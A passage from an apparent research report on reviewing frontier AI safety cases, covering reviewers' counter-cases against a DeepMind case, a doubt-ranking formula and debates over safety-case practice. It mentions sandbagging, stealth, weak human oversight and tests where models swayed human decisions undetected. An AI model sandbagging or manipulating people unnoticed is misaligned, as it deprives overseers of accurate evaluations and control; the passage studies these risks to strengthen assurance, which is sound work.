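The reviewers also wrote three arguments against the case as a whole. In these, they contend only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that the model will cause severe harm. In that respect, the arguments resemble undercutting defeaters more than exact ones.

One counter-case against the tests consists of six arguments, including sandbagging, the narrow range of tests, and the difficulty of telling a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but does not act on it. The reviewers joined the arguments with "or" because any one of them, if strong enough, would undermine DeepMind's claim.

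Another counter-case is about human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the model down. The reviewers point out that many copies of one model could make the same mistake at once, and that people tire of alerts and come to trust automated work. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

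According to the remaining counter-case, tests of a product are never enough for a system that could cause severe harm. An assessor would also want to know how the developer controls changes to the model, whether anyone has independently checked the testing software, who can stop a deployment, and whether the staff are competent. Someone checking DeepMind's tree node by node would probably not have raised these questions, because the tree contains no claims about the organisation. The reviewers took the questions from established practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

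### Separating the notation from the reviewers

The review found serious weaknesses, but it does not show how many of them the reviewers would have missed without CAE or defeaters. The same six people did the first reading and the structured work, so by the later stages they had spent much more time on the case and understood it better. They were also outsiders who set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, so, like the engineers at QNX, they had changed the question as well as the notation.

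No other team spent four person-months on a prose version of the same argument. METR's reviews show that experts can find inadequately supported claims in prose, but the reviewers examined a different company's reports and had access to unpublished material, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

The reviewers write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. This suggests that the later stages of the review were more important for explaining what was wrong with the case than for deciding whether it was good enough. The detailed list of problems is more useful to an author revising the case.

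The reviewers judged the safety case as support for a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or published it as exploratory research. Many of the gaps they found would matter less in a research paper.

### Which doubts to resolve first

The review lists 20 doubts without ranking them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* had proposed a way to set priorities. The team first deals with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, and then with those that would require the largest changes to the argument or the system if they proved justified. Otherwise people might spend weeks on a minor branch that a later revision removes. The remaining doubts each receive a score:

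score = (w₁ × P + w₂ × I) / (w₃ × F)

P is the probability that the doubt is justified, I is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if somebody refuted the doubt, and F is the effort needed to investigate it. The team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance. The table gives the two worked examples from the cyber argument, with all weights set to 1, and a third example invented for this report.

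| Doubt | P | I | F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| Managers may come under pressure to keep the system online | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| A cited report may have the wrong date | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.20 |

The wrong date comes first because it takes little effort to check. That is partly intended, since the method favours doubts that can be resolved quickly, but a team that relied on the score could spend its first week on trivial doubts. The score also does not account for how much harm would follow if a doubt were justified. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that the inputs are subjective, that the choice of weights strongly affects the order, and that the method assumes the doubts are independent.

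The first two steps seem more useful than the formula. In DeepMind's case, they would rank the doubt about whether severe harm requires both abilities near the top, because it could change the structure of the whole argument. The doubt about the small number of human results could wait, because a revised argument might need different tests.

### Objections to the new safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. In their example from the cyber template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is good enough. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in a different case, so it is probably not isolated.

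Basic CAE, however, allows evidence directly below a claim because its argument node is optional, and GSN allows this too. Feakins and colleagues also place evidence directly below goals in their own GSN sketch. The stricter rules of Assurance 2.0 therefore support their objection better than the notation they chose does.

Feakins and colleagues also object that most of these safety cases consider a model only once it is ready for deployment. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the planes don't crash in tests. The DeepMind reviewers make a similar point in their third counter-case. A partial reply comes from Lee and colleagues, who note that developers cannot predict all of a model's abilities from how they trained it. A record of careful training decisions would therefore be weaker evidence than an engine's design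 records, though still worth having. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect mathematical verification to struggle with such complex models.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing in their reply to an influential paper's suggestion that assessors review risk cases alongside safety cases. They say the British military rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. But after the Nimrod inquiry, the government rejected only a new name for safety cases. The paper's risk case would be a separate argument that a system is dangerous, much like the reviewers' counter-cases, which proved useful.

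According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a more basic objection, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they harm people's reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, and he would prefer risk reports. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to the paperwork exercises that safety engineers also dislike.

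This addresses the complaint about evidence but not the one about reasoning. A developer can collect evidence for years and still favour whatever supports the conclusion it wants, as Leveson also worries. Risk reports do not remove the problem, since Anthropic argued in its February report for a conclusion that METR found inadequately supported.

### Harms that nobody can list

DeepMind's safety case focuses on two abilities, stealth and situational awareness, to avoid listing every harm. It still relies on a completeness assumption, that no route to severe harm avoids stealth or situational awareness, and nobody can check that assumption against routes they haven't thought of.

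Eliminative argumentation is better suited to attacking such a premise than to establishing it. People can look for an example that supports the defeater "Unless a model could cause severe harm without stealth", and one good example is enough to confirm it. If they find none, the defeater stays open. The map then records how far they looked, which is useful to whoever has to accept the risk, but it does not show that severe harm requires stealth.

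*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests applying a fixed list of guidewords to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence to search for doubts, as chemical engineers do when they look for hazards. The person making the decision also keeps a register of what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. If they feel uneasy about the case, they look for the reason, and any unease that remains becomes a defeater.

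Some of the prompts are for checking whether a case looks coherent only because its authors have left things out. One is about whether they made it coherent by narrowing the boundary of the system. Applying that prompt to DeepMind's case would have led directly to one of its main weaknesses, which is that DeepMind tested the language model without most of the software and people around it.

Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working beside people. They started from DeepMind's case and eventually withdrew its premise about human oversight. They also devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case, but nobody has taken them yet.

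The overlap between independent readings could also indicate roughly how many doubts all the readers missed, as it did for the fallacies in Eurocontrol's safety cases. The DeepMind reviewers made six independent lists but published only the combined results, so nobody else can make this estimate. The estimate would not cover routes to harm that none of the six could have imagined.

For harms that nobody has foreseen, a developer can only limit what the safety case permits and for how long. DeepMind restricted its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers wanted measurable conditions. A confidence map could include defeaters such as "Unless the developer has given the model long-term memory since the tests" or "Unless another team has started using it". An engineer can check these every week without knowing how the model might cause harm. If either becomes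 true, permission to use the model lapses until somebody has reviewed the case.
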